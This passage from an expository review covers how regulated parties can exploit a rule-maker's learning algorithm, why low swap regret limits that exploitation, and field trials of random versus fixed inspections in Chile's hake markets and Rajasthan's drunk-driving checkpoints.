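| Pricing, buyer's value fixed | log T | log T + T_γ |
| Pricing, buyer's value varies | √T | √T + T_γ |

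For classification, Haghtalab and colleagues run about T_γ copies of the nudging method that Dong and colleagues used against myopic people. Each copy sees only T/T_γ of the T rounds, so its regret grows like (T/T_γ)^(3/4), and the total across all copies grows like T_γ^(1/4)·T^(3/4). With an effective horizon T_γ of 100 rounds, regret is about three times as high as with a myopic party, and the rule-maker needs 100 times as many rounds to bring its average regret down to the same level.

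In security games and pricing, the regulated party's patience adds to the rule-maker's regret instead of multiplying it. The rule-maker runs one test per batch and uses the best rule it knows while it waits for the next. The first few waits add a lot of regret because that rule is still poor, but later waits add less and less. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, prove that any seller's regret is at least of order T_γ, so no seller can avoid the extra term entirely.

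The rule-maker doesn't always need to know γ. For security games and pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues run several searches at once, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine their results. The searches with long enough delays remain reliable and fix any errors made by those with shorter delays.

All of this requires the regulated party's horizon to be short compared with the number of rounds. That assumption may be reasonable for a borrower who applies for a few loans in a lifetime, but it is much less reasonable for a utility that expects to outlast several heads of its regulatory agency.

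### When both sides are equally patient

If the buyer doesn't discount, T_γ equals T and the lower bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Amin and colleagues point out that the seller can still learn the buyer's value, for instance by choosing prices at random whatever the buyer does. The buyer then has no reason to lie, but has one again as soon as the seller uses what it has learned to set prices.

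The No Learning Theorem, from *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), covers a seller who commits to a pricing policy and a buyer whose value never changes. If both are equally patient, no policy earns the seller more on average than charging the best single-round price every time.

In one of their examples, the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best fixed price is 96, which earns an average of 32 a round. Suppose the seller instead has two rounds, and asks for 96 first and 35 after a refusal. A buyer with a value of 96 gains nothing by accepting the first price, so they refuse it and gain 61 in the second round. The seller's average falls to about 12 a round. Unlike the ratchet effect, this loss occurs even though the seller keeps its promises. The seller's best policy is to promise to ignore what it learns.

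How much harm a patient party can do also depends on how far it can depart from its best response. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a follower that doesn't discount the future but has a manipulation budget, a limit on the expected total of its squared deviations from the myopic best response. The leader estimates the follower's private type from noisy observations of its actions and sets incentives accordingly. In one of the paper's examples, a follower of type 1 wants the leader to believe it is type 3.

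The leader's worst-case regret grows in proportion to this budget, though never more slowly than log T or faster than T. A learner that can tell two similar types apart gives one of them a reason to imitate the other, so greater accuracy doesn't get round the limit. A simple rule that averages all past observations achieves the best possible rate, and the leader doesn't need to know the budget to use it. (The next section describes other games in which a learner's long memory works against it.)

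A little manipulation can even help a leader with a poor learning rule. Güçlü and colleagues consider a rule that uses only the latest observation and, on average, estimates a type of 1 as 0.46. When the follower tries to raise the estimate, it partly corrects this error. With a very small budget, this lowered the leader's regret by about 0.3%, but with a budget about thirty times larger, regret rose by about 6%. The benefit is too small to justify tolerating manipulation.

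*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models both sides as choosing a learning algorithm for the whole interaction, and looks for pairs of algorithms in which neither side gains by switching. If only one player knows the game, there is always such a pair that gives that player its Stackelberg value. In some cases, no such pair gives the uninformed player its Stackelberg value.

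Their proof uses two possible games. The uninformed player's payoffs are the same in both, so it can't tell from them which game it is playing. It would like to commit to action C in the first game and action D in the second. But in the second game the informed player gets close to 1 when its opponent plays C and close to 0 when its opponent plays D, so it behaves exactly as it would in the first game. Even if the uninformed player starts with a clue about which game it is playing, the researchers can construct, for any accuracy short of certainty, a pair of games in which the clue isn't enough.

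The uninformed player may work out which game it is playing, but it can't use that knowledge to get its Stackelberg value, because if it could, the informed player would have behaved differently to keep it from learning. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this obstacle disappears if increasingly accurate information arrives from outside the interaction. This gives a regulator a reason to use sources that the firm doesn't control, such as independent measurements. If neither player fully knows the game at first, the less informed one sometimes learns faster and does better.

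### Games where learning still pays

Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is a special case and that a leader can usually profit from learning, even against an equally patient follower. Their leader commits to a policy in advance and knows how likely each type of follower is. They say the leader learns effectively if followers' behaviour leads it to treat different types differently and it earns more than it would with the best fixed rule.

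A small change to the pricing example is enough. The buyer's value is still 8, 35 or 96, but the seller can now charge only 22, 40 or 61. The seller may choose among these prices at random, and the buyer decides before seeing the result, so only the average price matters. The best fixed policy charges 35 on average and earns 23.3 a round. With two rounds, the seller can do better by asking for 61 first, then keeping that price if the buyer accepts and dropping to an average of 35 if not. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 70 in total by accepting in both rounds and 61 by buying only in the second, so that buyer accepts at once. A buyer with a value of 35 waits, and the seller earns 26.2 a round.

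This example also shows why the positive and negative results are compatible. A seller who knew the buyer's value from the start could charge 61 or an average of 35, depending on that value, and would earn 32 a round. Learning raises the seller's revenue from 23.3 to 26.2, which is still short of 32. Albert and colleagues find that a learner can usually beat the best fixed rule, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find that it can't always do as well as if it had known the game. The order of moves also differs, since Albert and colleagues' leader commits before the follower chooses a strategy.

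Their word "usually" refers to games with random payoffs for the follower. They prove that learning is effective in a long enough game if some group of types responds to the best fixed rule in ways that no other type does, and the leader would prefer a different rule for that group. The probability that a random game fails this test falls in proportion to one over the number of types. In simulations with two types, 33% to 73% of games passed, depending on how many actions each side had. With five types, 60% to 99% passed. These figures understate how often learning works, because it also works in some games that fail the test, including the modified pricing game.

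However, regulation may resemble pricing more than a random game. Nearly every regulated firm wants a looser rule, just as nearly every buyer wants a lower price, so firms that should face a strict rule have good reason to imitate firms that should not. Albert and colleagues contrast their result, which concerns averages, with work by Balseiro and colleagues, who judge a policy by its worst case and find that a fixed rule is then best under certain conditions. A regulator that has to guard against the worst kind of firm has less to gain from learning than one that cares about the average firm.

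The guaranteed gain may also be small. In the general proof, the leader watches the follower for the whole game but promises to use what it learns only in the last round. To pass as another type, a follower would have to act against its own interests for many rounds in return for one round under a better rule. The promise is essential because acting on that knowledge earlier would make pretending worthwhile. A regulator using this strategy would have to leave a standard unchanged for years after learning that a firm could meet a stricter one.

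## Which learning methods can be exploited?

The buyers and firms in the previous section hid what the rule-maker wanted to learn, such as how much they would pay. A regulated party that knows the rule-maker's learning method may also be able to exploit the method itself by planning its conduct over many rounds.

In this section, the rule-maker learns and the regulated party plans. Much of the literature reverses these roles, with a bidder who learns and a seller who designs the auction, or small sellers who learn and a platform owner who plans. The results still apply here because they depend only on who learns and who plans. Zrnic and colleagues showed that a rule-maker that frequently retrains ends up as the follower, so it fits the learner's role well.

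*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a planner can get roughly its Stackelberg value against any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero. This value is the most the planner could earn as the leader of a one-shot game. To get it, the planner repeats its best commitment every round, and the learner comes to best-respond to it. The important question for a rule-maker is whether the planner can get more.

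### Learners that go by past totals

Many standard learning methods favour whatever would have worked best so far. The best known is exponential weights, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes how it works. The learner adds up what each of its k actions would have earned in all past rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it then plays each action with a probability proportional to

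(1 + η)^(that action's total),

where η is the learning rate. If the learner sets η = √(ln k / T) for a game of T rounds, its average regret is at most 2√(ln k / T). With three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.02 per round.

Deng and colleagues study a wider class, mean-based learners, which Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2018. A learner is mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total is far behind another's. More exactly, whenever one action's total trails another's by more than γT, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most γ, for some γ that shrinks to zero as T grows.

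Exponential weights is mean-based because it gives very little weight to an action whose total is moderately behind the leader's. In the case with three actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0105, so an action that trails by 500 has 1.0105^(−500) times the leading action's weight, or about 0.5 per cent. In general, trailing by γT divides an action's weight relative to the leader's by about e^(γ√(T ln k)), which grows without limit as T increases for any fixed γ.

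Exp3 can also be mean-based. It is a version of exponential weights for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took, as most lenders do. Durmann and Kleber (2026) prove in *Mean-based algorithms* that with so little feedback, γ can shrink no faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, such a learner needs about 10,000 rounds before it can reliably avoid an action that is worse by 0.01 a round.

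### Building a good record and spending it

Hartline's review analyzes a small game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, in which a planner exploits this reliance on past totals. Here the learner is a regulator that can play Left, Mid or Right, and the planner is a firm that can play Up or Down. Each cell lists the regulator's payoff first and the firm's second, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
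|---|---|---|---|
| Firm plays Up | ε, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Firm plays Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The numbers do not come from a real case, but Up can be read as complying and Down as cheating. Left then means trusting the firm, and Mid is a crackdown, which is worthwhile only against a firm that cheats. Right is a routine check that burdens an honest firm and that a dishonest one can beat.

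The firm's Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose it commits to complying with probability p. If p is below ½, the regulator's best response is the crackdown, and the firm gets −2. If p is between ½ and 1/(1 + ε), the best response is the routine check, and the firm gets 2 − 4p, which is never above 0. If p is higher, the best response is to trust the firm, and the firm gets 0.

The firm can do much better by changing its behavior over time. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the regulator always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is roughly what a mean-based learner does. The firm complies for 5,000 rounds and then cheats for 5,000.

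| Rounds | Firm | Regulator | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | complies | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | cheats | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | cheats | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

The firm earns 0.9 a round, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. It earns nothing while it builds a good record, but that record makes a crackdown look like a very bad choice. When the firm starts cheating, the regulator soon stops trusting it, but the total for a crackdown is still 4,500 below zero and takes the rest of the game to recover.

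Exponential weights shifts between actions more gradually than this, so the firm earns less in a short game. With the regulator's payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1 and the learning rate given above, the same plan earns the firm about 0.60 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.87 over a million.

The regulator that follows the highest total has no regret. It earns 500 while the firm complies, loses 500 before it stops trusting the firm, and gets nothing from the routine checks, for a total of 0. Playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned 0. In this game the regulator does almost as well as in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where it gets between 0 and ε a round, so the example is better evidence of the firm's gain than of the regulator's loss.

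In auctions, a seller can take the entire surplus from a buyer who learns with a mean-based method, a result of Braverman and colleagues that Hartline recounts. As Durmann and Kleber describe the scheme, the seller starts with low prices, so that aggressive bids earn high payoffs. It then raises prices, and the buyer keeps bidding aggressively because those bids still have the highest total payoff.

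A planner doesn't need to know which method it faces, because the two-phase plan works against every mean-based learner if the game is long enough. But *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that finding the best plan, or even one within some fixed amount per round of it, is NP-hard for a broad class of mean-based learners. This gives a regulator little protection, because the proof concerns the hardest games, which get larger as the number of rounds increases, and a firm needs only a profitable plan.

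Optimistic learning methods, which try whichever action has the highest payoff still plausible on the evidence, can also be exploited. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) finds that in some games a leader can give up some payoff to encourage this optimism with "honeypot rewards", then profit from it later and end up above its Stackelberg value.

### Why low swap regret removes the gain

The regulator in the example has no regret because ordinary regret compares its play with using a single action in every round. Swap regret takes each action separately and measures how much the regulator could have gained by replacing it with another every time it was used. The firm always cheated in the 4,500 rounds of routine checks, so cracking down in those rounds would have earned the regulator 4,500 more. Its swap regret, averaged over all rounds, is therefore 0.45 a round.

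Deng and colleagues prove that if average swap regret shrinks to zero, the planner's average payoff cannot stay above its Stackelberg value. In the proof, they group rounds by what the learner did.

1. Take all the rounds in which the regulator played some action b, and work out how often the firm used each of its own actions in those rounds. Call this mix α.
2. If swap regret is close to zero, then b is nearly a best response to α. Otherwise the regulator could have gained by replacing b.
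3. The firm's average payoff in these rounds is what it would get from committing to α if the regulator responded with b. When b is a best response, this is at most the Stackelberg value.
4. The same holds for every action the regulator used often, so it holds for the firm's average over the whole game.

Hartline adds a bound for learners that still have some swap regret. If their average swap regret is r, the planner gets at most its Stackelberg value plus Cr, where C depends on the game. In the example, C is 2 and r is 0.45, so Cr is 0.9, which is exactly what the firm earned.

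Blum and Mansour showed how to build a learner with low swap regret out of ordinary ones. The regulator keeps one copy of exponential weights for each action, and each copy is responsible for keeping regret low in the rounds when the regulator plays that action. In every round, the regulator sets its probabilities so that it is as likely to consult an action's copy as to play that action. Each copy learns from a round in proportion to how likely it was to be consulted. Since each copy has low ordinary regret on its share of the rounds, the regulator has low swap regret. The best bound Hartline gives for this method, with k actions and T rounds, is 2√(k ln k / T), so it needs k times as many rounds to guarantee a given level of swap regret as exponential weights needs to guarantee the same level of ordinary regret.

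The firm's plan fails against such a regulator. After about 500 rounds of cheating, the copy for Left recommends Right. But the copy for Right has little data from the years when the firm complied, and almost all the data it now receives is of cheating. It soon recommends a crackdown, which lasts for the rest of the game. The firm ends up with about −0.9 a round instead of 0.9, and would have done better to comply throughout.

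Deng and colleagues show that a learner with only two actions cannot be exploited if its ordinary regret vanishes. In hindsight, it could have replaced every action with the first, replaced every action with the second, or exchanged the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so if ordinary regret vanishes, swap regret does too. This result covers an inspector that can only pass or fail a firm, but not a lender choosing among many scoring rules, because each rule is a separate action. Vanishing ordinary regret also suffices in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

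### Every other learner is exploitable in some game

Low swap regret is also necessary to prevent exploitation. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learner has total swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a planner can earn R/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value would give it. The proof constructs this game from the learner's mistakes.

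1. The planner has one action for each round of the sequence, and that action gives the learner the payoffs of that round. If the planner plays these actions in order, the learner faces the original sequence and makes the same choices.
2. Some swap would have gained the learner R. In each round, the planner's payoff is half of what this swap would have gained. Its total is therefore R/2.
3. If the planner instead commits to a fixed mix of actions, the learner best-responds, and no swap can improve on a best response. The planner then gets at most 0, so its Stackelberg value is at most 0.

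The planner in this game profits exactly when the learner errs. A real firm's interests may be different, so a regulator with high swap regret isn't necessarily at risk from the firms it oversees. But it can't rule out that risk without knowing what those firms want.

### How far the protection goes

The protection can take a very long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the learner's choice of action barely affects its own payoff but greatly affects the planner's. Suppose that when a firm plays Up, it earns 1 if the regulator plays Left and nothing if the regulator plays Right. The regulator gains 0.01 from playing Right and nothing from playing Left. If the firm plays Down, both get nothing. The firm's Stackelberg value is 0, because the regulator's best response to any use of Up is Right. Yet if the firm always plays Up, a regulator that plays Left half the time has swap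 regret of only 0.005 a round, while the firm earns an average of 0.5.

To keep the firm's gain below 0.1, the regulator needs swap regret below 0.001. For a method tuned to payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound above guarantees this only after about 5.5 million rounds, or 15,000 years of daily decisions. A regulator might learn faster, but it can't count on it. A firm can exploit the regulator most on choices that matter little to the regulator's own measure of success but a great deal to the firm.

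A regulator with private information needs a stronger guarantee than low swap regret for each kind of information it receives. Suppose a tax office receives a bank's report on each taxpayer before deciding whether to audit, and the taxpayer doesn't know what the report says. The office could run a separate learner with low swap regret for each kind of report, but Mansour and colleagues show that a planner can still exploit these learners in some games. The grouping argument requires the office's whole plan, covering every kind of report, to be a good response to the taxpayer's conduct in the rounds when the office used that plan. Separate learners ensure only that each part of the plan is a good response on average over the rounds when the office used that part, and those rounds can differ from one part to another.

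Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, find a condition that is both necessary and sufficient in such games, and also in games where players take several actions in sequence. They call it low profile swap regret. It looks for a way to explain the average record of play as a blend of fixed behaviours by the planner, with the learner responding to each one, and measures how far those responses fall short of the best ones. Their algorithms run efficiently and limit the planner's total gain over T rounds to the order of √(dT), where d is the dimension of the game. However, computing profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard. A tax office could therefore run a method that is provably safe, while an outsider with the full record might have no quick way to check how it had done. (A later section discusses auditing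 sellers' algorithms for simpler kinds of regret.)

Several rule-makers facing the same planner may need to coordinate. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, prove that a planner can sometimes gain by varying its conduct even when every learner it faces has low swap regret. Several lenders that deal with one large broker could face this problem. The learners can protect themselves if they all run algorithms designed for this, but these algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium among the learners in every round. Collina and colleagues show that no fast method can give this joint protection in all games unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. If the learners could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner, but the law often restricts what competitors may tell each other.

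Even complete protection against exploitation only limits the regulated party to its Stackelberg value, which may be large. In Braverman and colleagues' pricing game, the seller's Stackelberg value is the monopoly revenue, so a buyer who can't be exploited may still face monopoly prices. In the score example, by contrast, the rule-maker loses less when people lead, provided they act together.

The Stackelberg value changes when players have budgets, as an inspectorate does if it can carry out only a limited number of inspections. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) uses a benchmark in which the leader commits to at most two phases of play and the follower makes its best response within its budget. If only the follower has a budget, one phase is enough.

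### Forecasts in place of best responses

A learner can also protect itself by making calibrated forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies a follower that can't see what the leader is doing, so it forecasts the leader's action and best-responds to the forecast. The forecasts need to be right only on average over the rounds in which they led the follower to the same response.

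This is enough to limit the leader to its Stackelberg value in the long run, because such a follower also has low swap regret. The leader in the paper is the principal, which is usually the rule-maker's role, but a regulator can equally be the follower that forecasts. In the example with ε = 0.1, a routine check is the regulator's best response only if it forecasts a 50% to 91% chance that the firm will comply. The firm never complied during the 4,500 rounds of routine checks, so a calibrated regulator could not have kept making them.

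A regulator's forecasts might be calibrated over a long history but badly wrong about recent events. The researchers therefore require calibration over every stretch of rounds, and give a forecasting method whose error over a stretch of n rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This lets a regulator respond to a change in a firm's conduct without waiting for the new evidence to outweigh years of old evidence.

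The leader can also get at least its Stackelberg value in the long run, even if it starts without knowing what the follower wants. But the upper bound on its shortfall after T rounds shrinks only like T^(−1/14), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving that bound takes about 16,000 times as many rounds, so the guarantee has little practical value for a rule-maker that leads.

### Choosing a method before knowing the opponent

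A regulator usually knows its own aims better than a firm's. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) ask which methods make sense for a learner in this position. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the planner then chooses the best sequence of actions against it. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well for the learner against every possible planner and clearly better against some.

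Average payoffs over a long game depend only on how often each pair of actions occurs. Their analysis therefore describes each algorithm by its menu, which lists the sets of frequencies the planner can bring about. The planner picks the set it likes best. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, so in the long run it makes no difference to either side which of them the learner uses. These algorithms are all Pareto-optimal, while exponential weights and its relatives are not Pareto-optimal in some games.

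Low swap regret isn't necessarily the best choice against every planner. Its menu is the smallest that any no-regret learner can offer, and a learner may gain by offering a larger one. In work on contracts cited by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, both sides do better when the learner uses a method that can be manipulated. A planner that earns more than its Stackelberg value may therefore also help the learner.

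*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to choose the extra items. The learner has a list of the types of planner it might face, with the payoffs and probability of each. If the learner requires its algorithm to have no regret, it can find the best such algorithm efficiently. That algorithm in effect offers each type a schedule of play, and switches to a method with low swap regret if the planner departs from the schedule. Without the no-regret requirement, the learner may do better, but the paper's general method becomes impractical when both the game and the list of types are large.

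A regulator could use this approach to offer firms an agreed sequence of inspections and standards, with stricter learning as the fallback. It would first have to list the kinds of firm it oversees and what each kind wants. The fallback protects the regulator only as well as low swap regret does.

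## Do inspected people learn the inspector's pattern?

The planners in the previous section knew the regulator's learning method exactly. A fish vendor or a driver knows much less, perhaps only that an inspector has come a few times, on certain days and in certain places. Large field trials in Chile and India have tested whether people learn an inspector's habits from so few visits, and whether unpredictable inspections work better.

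### Why visit at random

Inspection is a security game in which the inspector has too few visits to cover every site. Suppose an inspector can visit one of two markets each day. A vendor who sells banned fish gains $60 a day in the large market and $30 in the small one, and pays a $100 fine if the inspector comes. If the inspector always visits the large market, selling in the small one is safe. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, the expected fine is $50 in each market, which stops sales in the small market but not in the large one. If she visits the large market on 65% of days and the small one on 35%, the expected fines are $65 and $35, and selling is unprofitable in both.

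No fixed choice of market achieves this. The inspector gains if vendors know the odds, but they must not know where she will be on a given day. (A lender that has to publish its score has no such daily secret, so gaming of published scores needs other remedies.)

The inspector must also keep visiting when nobody is selling. Suppose a visit costs the inspectorate $10 and catching a seller is worth $50 to it. If she decides each morning whether to visit, she has no reason to go to markets where everyone obeys, and once vendors expect her to stay away, they start selling again. In the Nash equilibrium, she visits the large market on 60% of days and the small one on 30%, and vendors sell on 20% of days in each. At these rates, the expected value of a catch equals the cost of a visit, and the expected fine equals the gain from selling. If she instead commits to slightly higher probabilities of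 visiting each market, vendors stop selling altogether.

The argument assumes that vendors know the odds. Real vendors have to estimate them, and a different pattern of visits may work better while they are learning.

### A month-long ban in Chile

Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. The fishermen work at night from villages scattered along the coast, so the fisheries agency, Sernapesca, finds it easier to police the open-air markets where vendors sell the catch. Vendors move between these markets in groups called circuits, and each circuit sets up in the same places on the same days every week. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial that covered 106 circuits during the ban of September 2015.

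The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections, 39 on a regular weekly schedule and 44 on days that changed from week to week. Separately, they assigned 49 of the same circuits to one visit a week and 34 to two. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid $200, about two weeks' earnings. In some areas, including some without inspections, Sernapesca also used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers to respect the ban.

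To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 "mystery shoppers", mostly women between 40 and 50, who looked like typical customers. They asked for hake even when a stall had none on display, and made about 900 visits to stalls during the month. The inspectors did not know a study was under way.

### What a visit teaches

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a vendor learns from each visit that inspections are more common than she thought, which makes selling less attractive. But she also learns how inspectors search, for instance that they rarely look in the cooler at the back of the stall, and this makes selling safer.

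Her estimate of the chance of a visit on any day is

(a + visits so far)/(a + b + days so far),

where a and b describe her expectations before the month began. If selling is worth v, the fine is Ω, and p is her estimate, she can choose among three actions:

- sell openly, for an expected gain of v − Ωp
- hide the fish, for v − Ωp(1 − g) − c, where c is the cost of hiding and g is the chance that hiding saves her from a fine if an inspector comes
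- sell no hake, for 0.

The probability g rises with the number of visits she has had, up to some limit below 1.

The researchers' simulations use a fine of 18, a hiding cost of 0.1 and a limit on g of 0.7. If a = 1 and b = 19, a vendor for whom selling is worth 1 starts with an estimate of 5%. She sells openly, for an expected gain of 0.1. If one visit comes in the next ten days, her estimate rises to 6.7%, and she stops because open selling would now have an expected loss of 0.2. If three visits come, her estimate rises to 13.3%, and the expected loss from open selling is 1.4. But if those three visits have also taught her to escape 70% of fines, she can hide the fish for an expected gain of 0.18, so she keeps selling after three visits when she would have stopped after one.

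In the long run, the model gives the opposite result. By then the vendor knows the true inspection rate and has learned all she can about hiding. She sells only if the rate is below (v − c)/(Ω(1 − g)), which is 16.7% with these numbers, and more visits can only make selling less attractive. In the simulations, vendors with frequent visits sold more than the others between periods 12 and 24, and less afterward.

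The long-run threshold also shows when random visits are a mistake. Suppose the vendor works in two markets and the agency's visit rates across them can total at most 40%. If it splits the visits evenly, each market has a rate of 20%, and she sells in neither. If the rates can total only 25%, an even split gives 12.5% in each, and she sells in both. The agency then does better to put all its visits into one market. Learning to hide makes a shortage of visits more likely, because a vendor who can only sell openly stops selling at a visit rate of 5.6%, a third of the rate needed for one who hides.

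### What vendors did

The table gives the estimated change in the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake in any form, compared with circuits that had no inspections and no campaign.

| | Change in percentage points | Standard error | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, all types | −13 | 8.9 | $6.05 |
| Unpredictable days | −19 | 9.4 | $4.51 |
| Predictable days | −6 | 8.3 | $13.11 |
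| One visit a week | −16 | 9.0 | $4.13 |
| Two visits a week | −7 | 9.5 | $17.79 |
| Information campaign | −13 | 7.4 | $4.98 |

The gap between unpredictable and predictable days is statistically significant (p = 0.036), so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 4% of the time. The gap between one visit a week and two is not significant (p = 0.28). The two groups started the month alike, and the circuits with more visits were selling more hake by the end, which is suggestive. But the model allows extra visits to raise or lower sales in the short run, so either a rise or a fall would have been consistent with it. The researchers registered the trial but did not specify their tests of the learning model in advance.

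Vendors clearly learned to evade. Inspections cut sales of fresh hake on open display by 18 points and sales of hake in any form by 13, though the second estimate is less certain. Some vendors kept the fish out of sight and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and said they had bought it in August, before the ban, and inspectors rarely fined them. Many admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected circuits hid or froze it. After a fourth visit, almost every stall that sold hake hid or froze it.

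In uninspected circuits more than 10 kilometres from any inspections, the shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake after inspections began elsewhere. In uninspected circuits closer to inspected ones, about 4% of vendors sold hidden or frozen hake, so news of the inspections had probably spread.

The campaign alone led to no hiding or freezing. Vendors can hide fish from inspectors but must offer it to customers to sell it. Adding inspections to the campaign brought no clear further gain. The estimated effect of the campaign depends on who counts as exposed to it. The 13-point estimate comes from comparing circuits in municipalities where most neighbourhoods received the campaign. When the researchers counted only markets in the neighbourhoods that received it, the estimate fell to 7 points, with a standard error just as large.

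There are other reasons for caution. Comparisons with no action rely on only nine circuits, those with neither inspections nor the campaign. Hake sales there also fell by 36 points during the month, and the figures in the table are in addition to that fall. Inspectors made fewer visits than planned, and logged none to about three in ten of the circuits assigned to inspections. Circuits assigned two visits a week had about four in the whole month, and those assigned one a week had about 1.4.

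A vendor can hardly learn a weekly schedule from one or two visits, so any learning must have happened mostly in the circuits visited more often. There is some direct evidence of this learning: in the second half of the month, the same vendors were more likely to sell hake on weekdays when no inspector had come than on weekdays when one had. However, Sernapesca chose which markets to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience, so this comparison is not randomised.

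After the trial, the government expanded the information campaign and ran similar ones for three other species. Unpredictable visits had cost slightly less per fish saved, but the government expected vendors to find more ways around inspections.

### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

In 2010 and 2011, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan set up roadside checkpoints to catch drunk drivers. Such checks had been almost unknown there. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 223 police stations, 76 of which served as controls. One of the researchers, Nina Singh, was a Rajasthan police officer.

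Before the stations knew their assignments, each police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, and on the same day of the week where possible. Others rotated their checkpoints at random among the three places, on random days. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints, from one to three a week, and the length of the campaign, from about one month to three. All checks took place between 7 and 10 p.m.

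During the crackdown and the three months after it, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% across all the stations with checkpoints, compared with the control stations. The researchers credit these reductions to rotating checkpoints in their abstract, but their results section gives them for fixed and rotating checkpoints together. Rotating checkpoints alone cut night accidents by 35% and night deaths by 36%, although the evidence on deaths is weaker. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. An earlier version of the paper, by Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019), gives slightly smaller reductions for rotating checkpoints, 29% for accidents and 30% for deaths.

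The reason seems to be that drivers reacted to the fixed checkpoints. Police at those checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers as the weeks passed, and fewer per night at stations that checked more often. The number caught at rotating checkpoints hardly changed. If drivers had not reacted, police should have caught more at the fixed checkpoints, which were always at the best place. They caught about 10% more at the rotating ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

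Banerjee (2017) registered the trial more than five years after the checkpoints ended, so the registration can't be used to confirm which comparisons the researchers had planned. The police carried out only about 63% of the scheduled checkpoints. The researchers compared stations by the schedule each was assigned, which protects the comparison from bias but probably makes the measured effects smaller than they would have been with full compliance.

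Neither trial separates the effect of unpredictability from that of coverage. In Rajasthan, the rotating checkpoints were harder to predict, but they also covered three roads instead of one. A fixed rotation, such as road 1 every Monday and road 2 every Wednesday, would have shown the effect of coverage alone. In Chile, a visit on the same weekday usually meant a visit to the same market, so regular schedules tended to leave the circuit's other markets unvisited.

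### Learning by driving

Banerjee and colleagues explain the drivers' behaviour with a bandit model, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A driver learns about checks on a road only by driving on it, just as a gambler learns each machine's odds only by playing it. The driver's problem is harder than the gambler's because the crackdown can end without notice.

Each night, a potential drunk driver chooses one of three roads or stays at home. The expected cost of meeting the police on road r is

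π × λᵣ × C,

where π is the driver's estimate of the chance that the crackdown is still on, λᵣ is the estimated chance of a checkpoint on that road if it is, and C is the cost of meeting one. Drivers in the model also consider what a trip would teach them, because that knowledge would help them choose on later nights.

Nobody expects the crackdown, so π is 0 until a driver meets a checkpoint. If η is the chance that the crackdown ends on any night, π then jumps to 1 − η for the following night. After a trip on road r without a checkpoint, the new estimate is

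(1 − η) × π(1 − λᵣ)/[π(1 − λᵣ) + 1 − π].

The fraction lowers π because the driver has seen no police, and the factor 1 − η accounts for the chance that the crackdown ends overnight. If the driver stays home for a night, only 1 − η applies.

The researchers chose the values that best reproduced the accidents and arrests in the trial. By their estimates, drivers thought a crackdown had a 20.7% chance of ending each night, so drivers expected it to last only a few days. A driver who met a checkpoint and then stayed at home would think there was a 79% chance that the crackdown was still on the next night, and about a 10% chance after ten nights.

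Even so, drivers stayed away for weeks because they badly wanted to avoid a checkpoint. At first, the expected loss from taking road 2 was about 8,600 times π, in units where a driver's nightly changes of mood are worth about 1. At that rate, it takes about 39 nights at home for the expected loss to fall to 1. In the trial, the fall in drunk driving on road 2 also lasted about 39 days at stations with fixed checkpoints, but the researchers had fitted the model to the same data.

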